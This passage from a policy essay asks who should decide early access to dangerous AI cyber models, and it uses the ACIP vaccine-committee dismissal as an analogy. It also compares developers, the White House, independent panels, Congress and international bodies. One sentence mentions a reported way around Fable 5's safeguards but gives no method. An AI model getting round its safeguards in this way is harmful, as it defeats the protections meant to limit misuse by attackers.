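Current arrangements fall well short of this. Anthropic's public criteria for Red Team Access provide some publicity, but the White House has published no criteria for its "trusted partners". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the June executive order does not define the term or limit how long the partners' "early" access can last. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

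Publishing the order does not require naming everyone who has access. An attacker would gain little from knowing that makers of industrial equipment get access before marketing firms.

### The dismissal of ACIP

On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He announced the first replacements two days later. Selection had usually taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates and a detailed review of each, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026). Murphy is the federal judge in a lawsuit by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups against the government. He estimated that Kennedy's search had taken less than four months, even on the most generous view.

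ACIP's written rules did not prevent this. The Congressional Research Service noted three months later that the committee's charter and policy manual had not changed. In January 2026 the government bypassed even the new committee when it cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11.

On March 16 Murphy temporarily blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, the new committee's disputed votes and the shorter childhood schedule. American law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of members for the work they do. Murphy found that only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines.

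The ruling stopped the new committee without bringing back the old one. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that by October 6 ACIP had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), blamed a single judge who had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*. They appealed only the block on the appointees. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that some of the appeal judges also had doubts about that block, and that one judge could not tell what authority it rested on.

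Whoever is to blame, the country's main vaccine committee was out of action for more than six months. A delay like that would be far more damaging for AI access. Murphy's ruling came 40 weeks after the dismissals, twice the length of the head start that Mythos Preview gave its first users. The medical groups caused part of that delay by not challenging the new membership until November. But even after they asked for an urgent order in late January, the ruling took seven weeks, about a third of that head start.

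The JCVI may be no more secure. Its Code of Practice allows members to be dismissed only for failing in their duties or behaving in a way that makes them unfit, but the code has no legal force. Lim adds that no statute has fixed the committee's membership or procedures since Parliament repealed the relevant provisions in 2012. The committee's independence seems to depend largely on ministers continuing to respect it.

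### Companies and the White House

Five kinds of decision-maker could set the order for AI access. The table gives a rough comparison, and the entries are judgements rather than measurements:

| Who decides | What it knows | How fast it can act | Whom it answers to | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its model, its tests and its users | Hours | Owners and customers | Large customers; its own commercial plans |
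| The executive branch | Secret intelligence, and what companies report | A day | The president, voters and courts | Political allies; leading AI firms |
| An independent committee | Its members' fields, and what others show it | Weeks, or days if its rules are ready | Whoever appoints it | Appointments; members' ties to industry |
| Congress and the courts | Evidence from hearings and lawsuits | Weeks to years | Voters, for Congress; higher courts, for judges | Lobbying; partisan appointments |
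| An international body | What its members share | Probably months | Member governments | Powerful members |

A developer is the best judge of whether a particular applicant can use its model safely, because it sees how people use their accounts and can close an account immediately. It is a less reliable judge of who deserves access first. A cloud company that spends heavily on the developer's products is a more valuable partner than a volunteer who maintains a small program, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the order.

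Some choices are also political. Suppose two rival governments each claim to run the same country, and both ask Anthropic for a model to protect their ministries' computers. Helping either one could affect which survives. A rule such as "defenders first" does not decide between them, because each government would be defending its own systems. Anthropic's staff could choose thoughtfully, but nobody in that country gave them the authority to do so.

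The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. But it worries that a less well-meaning company could use the precedent to justify deciding who gets access to AI and what answers they receive.

The nearest thing to a defence of company choice comes from people who fear government control more. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) uses China as a warning. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. A year later it required security assessments for public AI services, and over time officials began to withhold approval until a service matched the state's values. Loesel thinks American reviewers could likewise go from asking whether a model helps hackers to asking why it disagrees with federal policy. He would leave release decisions to the companies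 and have CAISI test their models beforehand if the companies agree.

China is weak evidence for what would happen in a country with independent courts and competitive elections. But Loesel made a good point about the US government's leverage. He was writing in May, and within two months the government had restricted models from two companies. His alternative is less useful for setting an order, because testing a model does not rank the people who want to use it.

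The executive branch's main advantage is speed. On June 12 Amazon warned senior White House officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center, and the government imposed export controls the same day. An independent committee could hardly have met that quickly. The episode also shows how much officials rely on companies for information.

The order was issued that quickly, but with less legal care. It reached Anthropic as a secret letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful that answering someone's prompt counts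 as exporting the model, since the user never sees its weights or code. The government's own 2016 rule states that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. This weakens the argument the government could make that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities by collecting enough answers.

Adam Conner warns in a Center for American Progress article that an administration deciding in secret, with no public rules, could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, which is probably the best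 argument for national-security control. That argument supports a power to stop access quickly, but it gives officials no special claim to decide whether hospitals, banks or software firms get access first.

Just Security describes a different danger, in which the White House and the leading AI firms capture the process together. The June order has officials design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Large firms can then present their preferred partners as the government's choice, while the government gains influence over a valuable technology. One law firm has already advised companies to contact the relevant agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners, but a rural hospital is unlikely to have lawyers to do this.

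### A committee, Congress or an international body

An independent committee could include people whom neither companies nor officials have to consult, such as a hospital engineer, someone from a small water utility and a volunteer software maintainer. It would also cost little. In 2020 the CDC put ACIP's yearly cost at about $620,000, including staff. A committee on AI would need more money for secure offices and background checks, but still far less than the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered to Glasswing.

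An AI committee would have to rely on others for much of its evidence. The JCVI depends on a government health agency to model its options and draft its statements, and an AI committee that depended on developers in the same way could easily absorb their views. Test results from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute would give it a second source. Infrequent regular meetings need not make the committee slow. The JCVI's main committee usually meets only three times a year, but it held its first COVID-19 meeting within about two weeks of the government's request.

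Congress is the only one of the five with clear authority to create a binding American system. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support requiring government approval before companies release dangerous models. They conclude that officials would need a new law for this, because courts expect Congress to authorise such important decisions. They think such a law could survive a free-speech challenge. They worry more that the slow process American agencies must follow to write detailed rules may not keep up with AI.

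Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to define what an AI developer is entitled to, and from when, so that everyone knows when it can claim a fair hearing. This would protect the developer. A supplier of hospital software that is still waiting for access would probably have no claim of its own unless the law created one. (This is an inference.)

Courts can correct an unlawful decision, but usually too late to change who goes first. One company sued over the Fable and Mythos restrictions on June 23, eleven days after they began. Three days later the government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again. Most of the organisations that lost access needed a decision sooner than they could get one through an ordinary court case.

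An international body would be better placed than Anthropic to settle the claims of two rival governments. But it would be slow, and it would have little power over a model on American servers, just as COVAX had little power over the vaccine factories. It could more realistically divide software scans among national cybersecurity teams, using models that companies had agreed to provide.

### Laws about release and laws about order

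Most proposals for AI law deal with whether a company can release a model, not who should get it first. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set conditions for any government attempt to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Its article describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems, but does not mention an order of users in either.

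Those safeguards would have helped in June, when the government took two models away from everyone. They would help less against an unfair list of trusted partners, because officials who persuade a company to give a model to 20 organisations first can call the arrangement voluntary and argue that there was no restriction to review. A law meant to prevent cases like the election example would also have to cover the choice of partners.

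The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. It allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market, but it does not set an order in which users should receive one. The Commission could not use that power to make an American company give a European hospital earlier access, and threatening to close the market might only lengthen the hospital's wait.

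### Dividing the work

A better arrangement would give each body the part of the job it does best:

1. **Congress** creates an independent panel by law and requires developers of the most dangerous models to follow its published order or explain in public why they have not.
2. **The panel** ranks categories of users for each kind of capability, gives its reasons, and reviews the ranking every few months. It does this before the next model is ready, as the JCVI did before there was a vaccine.
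3. **The developer** tests the model, checks each applicant's security and applies the ranking. It gives every refused applicant a reason.
4. **A small appeals group** hears complaints from applicants and decides within a week.
5. **The executive branch** can suspend access in an emergency for a short fixed period, perhaps 14 days. To continue after that, it has to convince a judge, in a closed hearing if the evidence is secret.

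The panel would need better protection than ACIP had. The president, the leaders of both parties in Congress and professional bodies could each appoint some of its members to staggered terms. The law could allow dismissal only for misconduct, though a president might challenge that rule in court. If the panel could not meet, its last published order would stay in force, a fallback that American doctors did not have for new vaccine decisions after March 2026.

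Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic and OpenAI could ask an outside panel to publish an order and could promise to follow it, much as they already let outside groups test their models. A voluntary promise would be easier to break than a law, but publishing the order would at least let people see when a company had broken its promise.

This arrangement would work least well for unfamiliar capabilities. The panel would have to rank users for abilities that nobody had yet seen, and some discoveries would not fit any ranking. The cryptography findings are an example, because defenders could respond without seeing them, and telling even a 15-member panel would have increased the risk of a leak. In such a case the company and the government would decide between themselves, and the panel could only review their decision later. The company and the government would then have a reason to call the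 next capability exceptional, since they would not have to follow the panel's order.

A time limit on each exception would only reduce the problem, because a secret decision can do most of its harm in the first few weeks. The problem is smaller for the kinds of models that companies release most often. Each new cyber model attracts much the same applicants, including browser makers, banks, security firms and volunteer maintainers, so a panel could reuse most of its last ranking and focus on the few groups whose position had changed.
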